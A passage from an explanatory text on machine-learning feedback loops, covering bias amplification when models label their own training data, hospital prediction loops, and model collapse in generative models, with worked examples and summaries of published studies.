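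The difference grows with repetition. Let the training set start with 1,000 of these cut-outs, all labelled by people, and add another 1,000 in each round. The table gives the share with the label "asteroid", which is also the score that a well-fitted successor learns:

| How the new cut-outs get their labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 9 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label | 30% | 15% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
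| Likeliest label, but people label one in five | 30% | 18% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| Sampled label (average) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Before any retraining, operators could have recovered these asteroids by lowering the threshold to 0.25, but after one round of retraining on the most likely labels, doing so would recover none of them.

Sampling keeps the share steady only on average. If the loop starts with ten labelled cut-outs, three of them asteroids, and adds one sampled label at a time, the long-run share lands between about 16% and 44% in two cases out of three. As with the urn in the previous section, the chance results of early draws have a permanent effect. Engineers can avoid this randomness by storing the score itself, 0.30, as a "soft" label. Xie and colleagues and Arazo and colleagues both used soft labels, although the CIFAR-10 training also rewarded confident predictions,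 which works against preserving a 70:30 split.

### A limit on how far a bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derive a general result from this contrast. They imagine a photo-tagging model trained on pictures from the internet. Some users tag their new pictures by hand, and others accept the model's tags. When the developer collects pictures again to train an update, some of them carry the old model's tags.

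In their version of the loop, people label *m* new examples in each round and the current model labels *k* others. All of these join the existing data, and a new model trains on the whole set. The new inputs are always random draws from the same source, so only the labels can drift. The researchers track one statistic, such as the share of cooking pictures labelled as showing a woman. They define bias amplification as the difference between the average of this statistic in the model's labels and its average in the original human labels.

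The result depends on a number *δ*, the most by which the training procedure can shift the statistic in one step. If 70% of the training labels say "woman" and the trained model says it for 72% of the same kind of pictures, the shift is 2 points. Taori and Hashimoto call a procedure consistently calibrated when *δ* is small. They prove that if *δ* doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total amplification never exceeds

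*δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*,

however many rounds there are.

To derive the formula, let *D* be the excess bias in the training data once that bias has stopped changing, and assume that every model adds the full *δ*. The model's labels then have an excess of *D* + *δ*, and the human labels have none. Since the model supplies a share *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the new data, *D* must equal *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*D* + *δ*). Solving this gives *D* = *kδ*/*m*, so the model's own excess is *D* + *δ* = *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

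If people supply half of the new labels, a 2-point shift can grow to at most 4 points. If they supply a fifth, the limit is 10 points, and if they supply none, there is no limit.

Sampling labels from the model's predicted probabilities keeps *δ* small if the model has learned the right probabilities. Always choosing the likeliest label does not guarantee this, and in the 70:30 example *δ* is at least 30 points. But some classifiers that always choose the likeliest label still produce labels in about the original proportions over many inputs. Roughly, this happens because a network that has memorised its training set, including the random-looking labels, gives a new ambiguous input the label of a similar training example. Other researchers have observed this behaviour in image classifiers, but it remains a conjecture, and the guarantee of a small *δ* for such classifiers depends on it.

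The theorem compares the model with the original human labels, so if those already leave out crowded-field asteroids, a perfectly calibrated loop will go on leaving them out. It also assumes that people label a random sample of inputs, but in a survey they mostly label what the detector has passed to them, and those labels don't reduce the bias in the same way. Finally, the limit applies only to the statistic that someone chose to track, and an overall share can hide a loss. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) describes an experiment with image generators in which more than a fifth of the pictures still counted as bags after six rounds, although the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

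### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. The most stable used small pictures in ten classes, half of them dogs. The first model learned from 50,000 pictures, and each of 90 rounds added 5,000. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 points, and accuracy improved by 1.6 points. When it labelled half, the share rose by 0.3 points, and accuracy improved by 2.4 points. Accuracy improved because the dataset was growing, so an engineer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the slow increase in bias.

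The researchers then repeated the test but trained each model on a random 50,000 of the accumulated pictures. The bias grew more than before, which suggests that the growing dataset had limited the increase in the earlier test.

The second task was to identify what people in photographs were doing and who they were. The researchers looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the original labels were female, about 70% on average. The first model labelled the person female in 90% of the pictures. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when it labelled half. For activities with mostly male labels, the share labelled female fell below 10%.

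Most of the distortion was present before any feedback. The first model, trained entirely on human labels, shifted the share by 20 points, and the 16 rounds that followed added only another 5 to 7. The initial shift was so large that the theorem's limit was above 100% and guaranteed nothing. An engineer could have anticipated the problem by comparing the first model's labels with its training data.

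For the third task, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences, and its completions made up 80% of the new training examples. In one version it sampled words roughly in proportion to their probabilities, and in the other it searched for the most likely completion. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a simple sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search. The second increase exceeded the theorem's limit, which the researchers had calculated from an estimate of *δ* that can be too low.

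The share of toxic completions held steady at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with the search. The original text was 23% toxic. A loop can also reduce an unwanted quality while moving the output further from the data.

As a further check, the researchers made the model memorise its training text, expecting it to behave more like a sampler. This cut the final number of quotation marks under the search from 5.7 to 0.8. The result supports their explanation, but memorisation isn't a practical fix because it made the model far worse at predicting new text and led it to copy more from its training data.

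### Hospital predictions that change the outcome

Astronomers can check a label in an asteroid archive by looking again, because a wrong label doesn't affect the asteroid. This isn't always possible in medicine, where a prediction can change what happens to the patient, so that the correct label no longer exists.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. If it wrongly marks a patient as dying, doctors may switch to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The death then makes the prediction look correct in the records. Suppose 10 of 100 patients would die anyway, and the model wrongly marks 20% of the other 90, or 18 patients, as dying. If those 18 die as a result, the records show 28 deaths instead of 10.

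The researchers simulated this with records of real hospital stays. They trained models on the earliest years, updated them annually and assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. The models got worse over time, but they could appear stable or even improving when measured against the corrupted records. Because real doctors would overrule some of the predictions, the simulation shows how the damage could build up but not how fast it does in hospitals.

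In one comparison, two models began with about the same number of wrong labels, but the errors followed different patterns. The first model wrongly marked 20% of the survivors, and a random half of those errors entered the records. The second used a stricter threshold that reduced the false alarms to 10%, and all of them entered the records. The first model deteriorated less. The stricter threshold had removed the borderline errors and kept the most confident ones, which a successor can easily learn as a rule.

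Several other choices mattered:

- **The threshold.** The setting with the best initial balance of precision and completeness gave false alarms for 19% of survivors. A setting with 9% did better in the long run.
- **The size of the model.** When false alarms were common, large networks deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard techniques against overfitting helped substantially.
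- **Old data.** In a test with income records, frequent updates did no extra harm as long as all the earlier data stayed in the training set. When a sliding window discarded old data, frequent updates did considerably more damage.

Methods for finding wrong labels worked poorly. On credit records, none identified the loop's errors better than chance. On the hospital data, a crude rule did best: each update excluded every patient the model had marked as likely to die, so the next model could learn only from patients the old one had marked as safe, including those who died.

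An asteroid survey has the opposite problem, because its wrong labels come from rejections. The equivalent rule would leave out everything the detector rejected and take negative examples only from candidates that it accepted and astronomers later dismissed. That would keep most missed asteroids out of the negative examples. But those examples would be a narrow selection of difficult false alarms with little ordinary empty sky, so the successor's training set would also need some checked empty images.

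Correct predictions can also bias later data. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with certain symptoms would deteriorate without early treatment. A model flags all 100, doctors treat them early, and only 20 deteriorate. A successor trained on those records estimates such patients' risk at 20% and no longer flags them, so they lose the early treatment that lowered their risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this kind of updating mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* and show that actual performance can get worse even when the model-fitting procedure improves.

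Hospitals have begun to encounter this problem. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests retraining a model only after removing outcomes it may have influenced. A hospital can do that only if it has recorded which patients the model affected, and the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* stresses the need for such tracking.

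### Chains of classifiers and small groups

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed the effect over a longer chain of models, mainly with pictures of faces. The same image generator supplied new faces in every round. A separate classifier, whose labels were treated as correct, labelled the faces for the first model, and each later model learned from its predecessor's labels. Because the generator stayed the same, any change along the chain had to come from the labels.

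Accuracy fell over the generations, and differences between groups of people grew. The effects were stronger when each round also trained a new image generator on the previous one's pictures, which adds the problem of model collapse. In one such experiment, accuracy dropped by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. Because both loops were running, we can't tell from this result how much damage retraining on labels alone would have done.

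Wyllie and colleagues also found that developers unaware of the loop will overestimate how accurate and fair their models are, much as a test against the old catalogue overstates a detector's completeness. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) similarly reports that when language models were trained repeatedly on synthetic text, differences between demographic groups grew even while the models got better at predicting text, well before the usual signs of collapse.

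Astronomers could run the comparison of successive detectors suggested earlier as a chain of this kind, testing every generation on the same asteroids, chosen without using any of the detectors. The face and hospital experiments make it plausible that a blind spot would grow, but they can't show how fast it would grow with telescope images.

Wyllie and colleagues reduced the unfair effects of the loop by filling each training batch as evenly as possible from every combination of group and label. This method requires knowing each example's group, and it reuses scarce examples more often, including any with wrong labels. A survey could balance its batches by brightness and crowding, which are known for every detection. But balancing, like the reweighting described earlier, can't help with a kind of asteroid that no detector has found.

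## How generative models lose rare cases

A generative model produces its successor's training examples, so any kind of asteroid it never generates is missing from that data. A detector that mislabels a rare asteroid still leaves it in the images. Chains of generative models tend to lose rare cases first and most of their variety later, which researchers call model collapse. The effect is easiest to analyse under replacement, where each generation trains only on samples from the one before.

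### Losing a case by chance

The simplest generative model is a table of frequencies. It counts how often each kind of example occurs in its training data and generates each kind at that rate. Suppose one asteroid in 1,000 has a tail, and the model generates 1,000 examples. The chance that none of them has a tail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model, trained on those examples, counts zero asteroids with tails and generates none, and neither does any later model in the chain.

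If some asteroids with tails appear, the next model starts from that number. The number stays the same on average from one generation to the next. It can recover from a low value but never from zero, so the losses add up.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how quickly this happens. One way to derive their result is to follow a single example of a rare kind in a large dataset. It leads to one copy in the next dataset on average, but the actual number varies, and the chance of no copies is e⁻¹, or 37%. Let *s*(*k*) be the chance that the example still has descendants after *k* rounds. Each of its copies in the first round has descendants *k* rounds later with probability *s*(*k*), so the expected number of such copies is *s*(*k*), and the chance that there are none is exp(−*s*(*k*)). Therefore

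*s*(*k* + 1) = 1 − exp(−*s*(*k*)), starting from *s*(0) = 1.

A kind with *c* examples in the original data survives unless all *c* lines die out, so its chance is 1 − (1 − *s*(*k*))ᶜ:

| Examples in the original data | Still present after 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 96% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

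After many rounds, *s*(*k*) is close to 2/*k*, so the number of rounds a kind lasts is roughly proportional to how common it was at the start. A word that occurred 1,000 times has about a 98% chance of surviving 500 rounds. The few rare kinds that survive become more common, which keeps the average count constant. Of the kinds that began with one example, only 2% remain after 100 rounds, with about 50 examples each.

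If the chain continues long enough, one kind replaces all the others. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2023) shows that each kind's chance of being the one left equals its original share. Asteroids with tails would therefore have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the only kind in the dataset.

Neural networks treat similar examples alike rather than simply counting them, so they can generate something close to a case missing from the training data. They can also generate things that never existed.

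### A bell curve that narrows

Brightness varies continuously, so a model might describe it with a bell curve, or Gaussian, instead of a table. The curve has a centre, *μ*, and a variance, *σ*², which is the average squared distance of values from the centre. In each generation, the current model draws *n* values from its curve, and the next model fits a new curve to those values alone.

The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the values most probable. It puts the centre at their average, *m*, and sets the variance to their average squared distance from *m*. This comes out slightly too small, because *m* lies closer to these particular values than the true centre does:

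sum of (*x* − *m*)² = sum of (*x* − *μ*)² − *n*(*m* − *μ*)².

The first term on the right averages *nσ*². The second averages *σ*², because the mean of *n* values has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Dividing the difference by *n* gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/*n*) × *σ*². Every generation shrinks the curve in the same way, so after *t* generations the expected variance is

(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ × *σ*².

After 100 generations of 100 values each, about 37% of the original variance remains. The shrinkage affects rare values most. About 1 value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre of the original curve. With 37% of the variance and the same centre, only about 1 in 1.4 million would lie that far out.

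The centre of the curve also shifts by a random amount each generation. The variance of this shift is *σ*²/*n*, which equals the average decrease in the curve's own variance. After 100 generations, the centre has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. As each model's range narrows, the centres of separate chains spread apart. A hundred chains would together still cover roughly the original range, but most of them would cover only a small part of it.

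Statisticians can correct the shrinkage by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives an unbiased estimate and keeps the expected variance at *σ*² in every generation. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance itself still goes to zero with probability 1.

The two facts fit together because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. In an exaggerated case, the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. One of each leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the variance, so a chain with 50 of each keeps less than a millionth. The average stays at 1 only because a tiny number of chains get far more 1.5s than 0.5s and grow enormously. More generally, if a factor varies around an average of 1, its logarithm averages less than zero. Over many generations the sum of the logarithms falls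 without limit, so the variance shrinks towards zero.

For 100 values per generation, the table compares the average variance with that of the median chain:

| Generations | Maximum likelihood, average | Maximum likelihood, median | Unbiased, average | Unbiased, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

The correction slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) likewise reports that biased estimates make collapse worse and that removing the bias slows it.

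Larger samples slow the narrowing in proportion to their size. With a million values per generation, the curve would need about a million generations to narrow as much as it does in 100 generations with 100 values. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse takes a long time, at least in simple models fitted almost optimally to many samples.

### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error, and the main one is the finite number of samples. Rare cases can drop out whenever a model generates a finite dataset, and this error disappears only as the dataset becomes infinitely large.

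The model family may also be too limited to represent the data. For example, a dataset might contain the distances from the Sun of equal numbers of main-belt asteroids and objects beyond Neptune. A single bell curve fitted to these distances would peak in the gap between the two groups, however much data there was. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next generation's data come from a bell curve, which another bell curve can fit perfectly.

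Finally, training can fail to find the best solution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For instance, the training method may favour certain solutions, or the objective may reward the wrong thing. The 2023 preprint did not yet distinguish this source of error from the limits of the model family. Errors from different sources can partly cancel, but the team found that they more often compound.

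In practice, collapse can appear within a few generations, much faster than the bell curve narrows with a large sample. Two possible reasons are imperfect training and how people choose which samples to use.

### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues first called the effect "model dementia" but renamed it after readers objected that the name trivialised the illness. In their main experiment, they further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the original articles and had it generate the next 64. They trained the next generation of the model on this generated dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran each experiment five times.

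Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between when it predicts real text, so lower is better. The model's perplexity fell from 115 to 34 after extra training on the real articles. It then rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained only on generated text. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor, although those models also made ten passes through their data instead of five.

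Over the generations, the models produced more and more passages to which the first model would have given a high probability. They also produced some that the first model would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, one prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples, because the team generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most likely continuations at each step. Beam search discards unusual wording even if the model's probabilities are perfect, as Taori and Hashimoto's comparison of search and sampling suggests. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition to check whether repeated phrases were causing the collapse, but perplexity doubled and the models remained at least as prone to collapse. But the experiment may understate the problem in other respects,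 because every generation started from real prompts and the team always built on the model that had performed best on the original task.

They also tested two simpler kinds of model, summarised in DeepLearning.AI's *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*. One was a mixture of two bell curves, which they refitted for 2,000 generations with 1,000 samples each. The other was an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a few numbers and reconstructs the pictures from those numbers, which they retrained for 20 generations on handwritten digits. In both cases, later models increasingly generated the first model's most likely outputs. How fast the models collapsed, and whether they ever collapsed completely, depended on the details.

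### Favouring the best samples

People who use generators often pick the best pictures by hand or choose a setting that keeps the output close to typical examples. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) use a number *λ* between 0 and 1 to describe how strongly users favor such pictures, where 1 means no preference. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, which they named by analogy with mad cow disease.

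For the bell curve, each model generates values with *λ* times the fitted variance. After *t* generations, the expected variance is *λ*ᵗ × *σ*², even with the unbiased correction. If *λ* is 0.9, 35% of the original variance remains after ten generations, slightly less than after 100 generations of maximum-likelihood fitting to 100 values. Larger samples don't prevent this loss, because it isn't caused by chance.

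They tested the effect on two image generators, one trained on photographs of faces and the other on handwritten digits. Each model after the first learned only from its predecessor's pictures. For a generator, precision is the share of its pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that resemble something it generates. When the generators did not favor typical pictures, precision and recall both fell over five generations, and a faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger each time. When they did favor typical pictures, with *λ* at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose but recall fell even faster.

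A ten-generation run with digits shows the trade-off. Without a preference, the digits became illegible and the ten separate groups merged into one. With *λ* at 0.8, the digits stayed realistic, but the generator produced only about one version of each. Anyone judging the pictures one at a time would prefer the second generator, because the loss of variety isn't visible in a single picture.

Language models have a similar setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones. At 0.7, a word with a 10% chance against a single alternative at 90% falls to about 4%. If the next model learns that rate perfectly and uses the same setting, the word falls to about 1%, and then to about 0.2% a generation later. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list low temperature among the settings that remove rare events from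 generated text before it becomes training data.

### From new pictures to copies

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, argue that narrowing variance is the wrong thing to watch in image generators. They trained chains of diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. The first model in each chain learned from between 1,024 and 32,768 small photographs, and each later model was trained from scratch on only its predecessor's pictures. They then measured the average distance between each generated picture and the most similar picture in its model's training data. The closer this distance is to zero, the more the model is copying its training data rather than generating new pictures.

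This distance fell almost exponentially. The chain that began with 32,768 photographs generated new pictures at first but later only copied. The smallest chain was already copying in the first generation. A bell curve fitted to 32,768 values would lose less than 0.1% of its expected variance in 20 generations, so the bell curve is a poor guide to how quickly these models deteriorated.

The counting example may be a better guide once a model starts copying its training pictures. If it copied them at random, each picture would start with one copy, and according to the first row of the survival table, only 16% of the different pictures would be left after ten rounds. A model that only copies also can't replace the pictures that are lost.

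The generated pictures still covered about the same overall range but gathered into many tight clusters. Shi and colleagues tracked this clustering by estimating entropy, here a measure of how spread out the pictures are, from the distance between each picture and its nearest neighbour. Entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the copying measure, while variance tracked copying much less closely. Entropy and the copying measure would be somewhat correlated anyway, because both use distances between neighbouring pictures.

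An intervention by Shi and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They generated twice as many pictures as they needed and kept those that were far apart from one another. This raised the entropy, and the next models copied less. When earlier data remained available, the selection also favored real photographs. In one chain with faces, these made up 65% of the eighth training set instead of 12.5%, so part of the benefit there probably came from real data. Shi and colleagues leave open why entropy falls in the first place.

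### Narrowing before the usual measures get worse

If variety declines before ordinary test scores do, engineers could get an early warning. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) reports this order in five chains of a small language model trained on very short stories. Entropy here measures how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are. It fell below half its original value in generation 4 (the median of the five chains), while perplexity on real text rose to more than five times its lowest value only in generation 6. In all five chains, entropy passed its threshold before perplexity did.

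The size of that lead depends on the two limits, which are arbitrary. Zhang also ran the larger model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and those figures show the whole course. The last column is added here for comparison, because a model with accurate probabilities should have an entropy close to the natural logarithm of its perplexity:

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity | Logarithm of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
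| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 3.91 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 5.34 |

Entropy fell below half its starting value in generation 4, but by then perplexity had already more than doubled from its lowest point. An engineer who set the limit at twice the lowest perplexity, instead of five times, would have had both warnings in the same generation. The earlier rows are better evidence for the claim. By generation 2, perplexity had improved by a quarter, so better predictions could explain some of the fall in entropy. But they don't explain all of it, which suggests that the model was becoming overconfident. Entropy and perplexity come from different sets of text, so the comparison is approximate.

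The design also made narrowing more likely. In the short-story chains, the generator sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens. The share of generated text rose in steps from 25% in generation 1 to 100% in generation 4, when entropy typically crossed its limit. The experiment therefore can't show how long the delay would be with a constant mixture or unrestricted sampling.

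Zhang also claims that models become harder to repair before the damage is visible. In one chain, brief retraining with 0.5% real text brought perplexity to 64 for the generation 2 model, 57 for generation 4, 92 for generation 6 and 124 for generation 8. The generation 4 model was slightly easier to repair than the generation 2 model, which doesn't fit the claim. Longer retraining with 10% real text brought all four to between 37 and 41. Much of the damage was therefore reversible, as long as real text was still available.

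### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with pictures of bags, developed a way to forecast such losses without running whole chains. In their tests, each generation trains on 128 examples, some real and some from the previous model. Their method estimates the probability that, after six rounds, the most typical members of a rare group will have fallen below half their proper share.

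Whether a model loses a rare group depends partly on how many rare examples are in its training set. Suppose the next training set has 128 examples, 40 real and 88 generated. If the rare group makes up 5% of real cases and 2% of the current generator's output, the set will contain 40 × 0.05 + 88 × 0.02, or about 3.8, rare examples on average. The team can also calculate the exact chance of getting none, one, two and so on. What a model will generate after training on, say, three rare examples depends on the type of model, so the team measured this by training many models for a single generation. They combined these measurements with the calculated chances to forecast the risk of losing the group over six rounds, and fixed their forecasts before running the chains that tested them.

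On simple two-dimensional data, the forecast risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of model. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a common sampling method called DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. Outliers built up over the rounds until they made up 47% of its output on the rare side, and this build-up wasn't visible in models trained for a single generation. Stopping the sampling early removed most of the outliers and reduced the error to 4.9 points.

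The method also worked on pictures of clothing with bags as the rare group. Its average error over 16 settings was 3.35 points, and the limited number of test chains alone would have produced an error of 2.77 points. In another test, bags made up 20% of real pictures, and 72 of every 128 training pictures were real. Typical bags fell below half their share in 9% of chains, compared with a forecast of 11%. When the team slightly distorted the generated pictures before reusing them, that rose to 35%, which matched the forecast.

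The training sets were very small, and every round included some fresh real data. The method requires someone to define the rare group beforehand and supply real examples of it, so it can estimate whether a known group is likely to fade but can't identify one that nobody thought to track.

### Lost modes and blind spots

A generator that has lost a mode, the statistical term for a cluster of similar cases, resembles a detector with a blind spot. With either, average scores can stay good, a test set from the same source won't contain the missing cases, and reweighting can't restore a kind of case that is completely absent.

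An asteroid that a detector misses is still in the survey's images. But when generated examples replace a generator's earlier training data, the latest dataset contains no examples of a kind the generator has stopped producing, and recovering that kind requires older data or new observations. New images also give a detector more chances to encounter the kind of asteroid it misses, while a generator trained only on generated examples gets no such chances.

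Generators and detectors also miss rare cases for different reasons. A generator can lose a rare kind of sample by chance, even if every model in the chain fits its data perfectly. Two chains that start from the same data may therefore lose different rare kinds, and combining their output would restore some of them. A detector's blind spot has a systematic cause, so detectors trained on the same catalogue will tend to share it. A preference for typical samples makes generators more like detectors, because every chain then loses the same unusual cases.

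Raising a generator's temperature has much the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold. It brings back cases whose probability is low but not zero, but it also produces more nonsense.

A lost mode can also become a blind spot in a detector trained on the model's output. Suppose a survey trains its detector on artificial asteroids from a generative model that no longer produces fast ones. Even if every label in the training set were correct, the detector would have no examples of fast asteroids to learn from.

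## When fresh data or checking keeps the loop stable

The generators in the previous section collapsed under replacement, where each generation trains only on its predecessor's output. In practice, a survey keeps its old images and adds new observations every night, and someone usually discards the worst model-made examples. Each of these practices can stabilise a loop, but the theorems that show this rest on different assumptions, and a blind spot violates some of those assumptions.

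### Keeping the old data

Accumulation means adding each generation's output to the existing data. To see why this helps, suppose a survey estimates the average brightness of some kind of asteroid by averaging *T* measurements, and the estimate has a random error with variance *v*. A model then generates *T* new values around that estimate, with the same scatter as the real measurements. The average of the new values differs from the estimate by a new random error, also with variance *v*.

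When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the next model inherits the old error and adds a new one. The variances of independent errors add, so after *n* generations the expected squared error is *n* × *v*, where *v* is the variance of the error added in each generation.

Under accumulation, the new batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data in generation *n*. The older data average to the previous model's estimate, and the new batch is centred on that estimate too, so the estimate moves by only 1/*n* of the fresh error. The expected squared error is therefore

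*v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *v*.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove this limit for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. There, *v* is *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in each label. They also consider a scheme in between, in which each model discards the old data but trains on a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would be. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first generation's:

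| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Long run | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it, and that nobody selects among the generated examples. The inputs stay the same in every generation and the model generates only the labels, so it can't lose or gain a kind of input. Even in this favourable case, accumulation limits the damage but never brings the error below the first model's.

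Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on small language models, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic.) The measure is cross-entropy loss on held-out stories, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 4, replacement with a growing dataset |
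|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | no result |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | no result |

Under accumulation, the later models were slightly better than the first, but they also trained for longer because the dataset had grown. The last column shows that a larger dataset doesn't help enough without the original stories. The generated stories were also less useful than real ones. In a test with a fifth of the stories, a fourth-generation model made one pass through the accumulated data and reached a loss of 2.28. A first-generation model that made three passes through the original stories reached 1.99, although it processed less text in total.

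Results with other kinds of data were mixed. A model that generates the shapes of molecules had roughly constant error over eight generations of accumulation. The error of a model that generates faces kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear. The model could still reproduce glasses from a real photograph of someone wearing them, but it rarely generated them otherwise.

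With accumulation, the bell curve also stops narrowing. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Collapse or Thrive?* that with 100 values per generation, the average variance settles at about 98% of the original. The centre ends up about 0.13 standard deviations from where it started, compared with 0.8 after 100 generations of replacement in the earlier example.

The drawback is that the hundredth model has to train on a hundred times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested keeping all the data in a pool but training each model on a random subset of constant size. In five settings, from bell curves to language models, the error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. In the brightness example, a similar calculation gives a limit of about 2.9 times *v* instead of 1.64 times.

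A fixed budget is riskier for rare cases than those averages suggest. After 100 generations, a random subset contains only about 1% of the original examples. If the survey recorded a strange asteroid only once, that record remains in the pool, but the next model has about a 1 in 100 chance of training on it. The survey could avoid this by including its rare real examples in every training set.

### Errors in the same direction

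The limit of 1.64 depends on the fresh errors being random, so they partly cancel. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simulation of two estimation methods under replacement. Both had the same expected squared error in a single round, but half of the second method's error came from a constant shift. The second deteriorated much faster. After 100 rounds, random errors alone give about 100 times the squared error of one round, while the method with the shift gives about 5,000 times.

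A constant shift also makes accumulation fail, though slowly. Suppose every generated batch is too bright by an amount *b*, relative to the model that produced it. Generation *n* then moves the estimate by *b*/*n*, so the total shift is *b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*). The sum in parentheses grows without limit, but it reaches only 4.2 after 100 generations and 6.5 after 1,000.

Likewise, if each generation underrates faint asteroids a little more than the last, keeping the old data slows the growth of this blind spot but doesn't stop it.

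### Adding new real data

New observations pull the estimate back towards the truth. If a share *r* of each generation's data is new and real, then under replacement an inherited error is multiplied by 1 − *r* every round. The squared error in the brightness example settles at *v*/(1 − (1 − *r*)²). This is 1.3*v* when half the data are real and 5.3*v* when a tenth are.

Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved that a loop of generative models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data is stable under certain conditions. As Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise them, the first model must be close enough to the real data, and the share of real data must be large enough. The proof also assumes that each model continues training from its predecessor's parameters, whereas developers normally train a new frontier model from scratch. A loop that doesn't meet these conditions may still be stable.

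Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported on research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may keep AI models from degrading. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for how small the real share can be for a bell curve in any number of dimensions. In their setup, all data accumulate, each new batch mixes real and generated values, and nobody knows which are which.

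The brightness example shows where the condition comes from. In generation *n* the new batch makes up 1/*n* of the pool, and a share *r*ₙ of that batch is real. An inherited error therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r*ₙ/*n*. Multiplying these factors together gives zero in the long run only if the sum

*r*₂/2 + *r*₃/3 + *r*₄/4 + …

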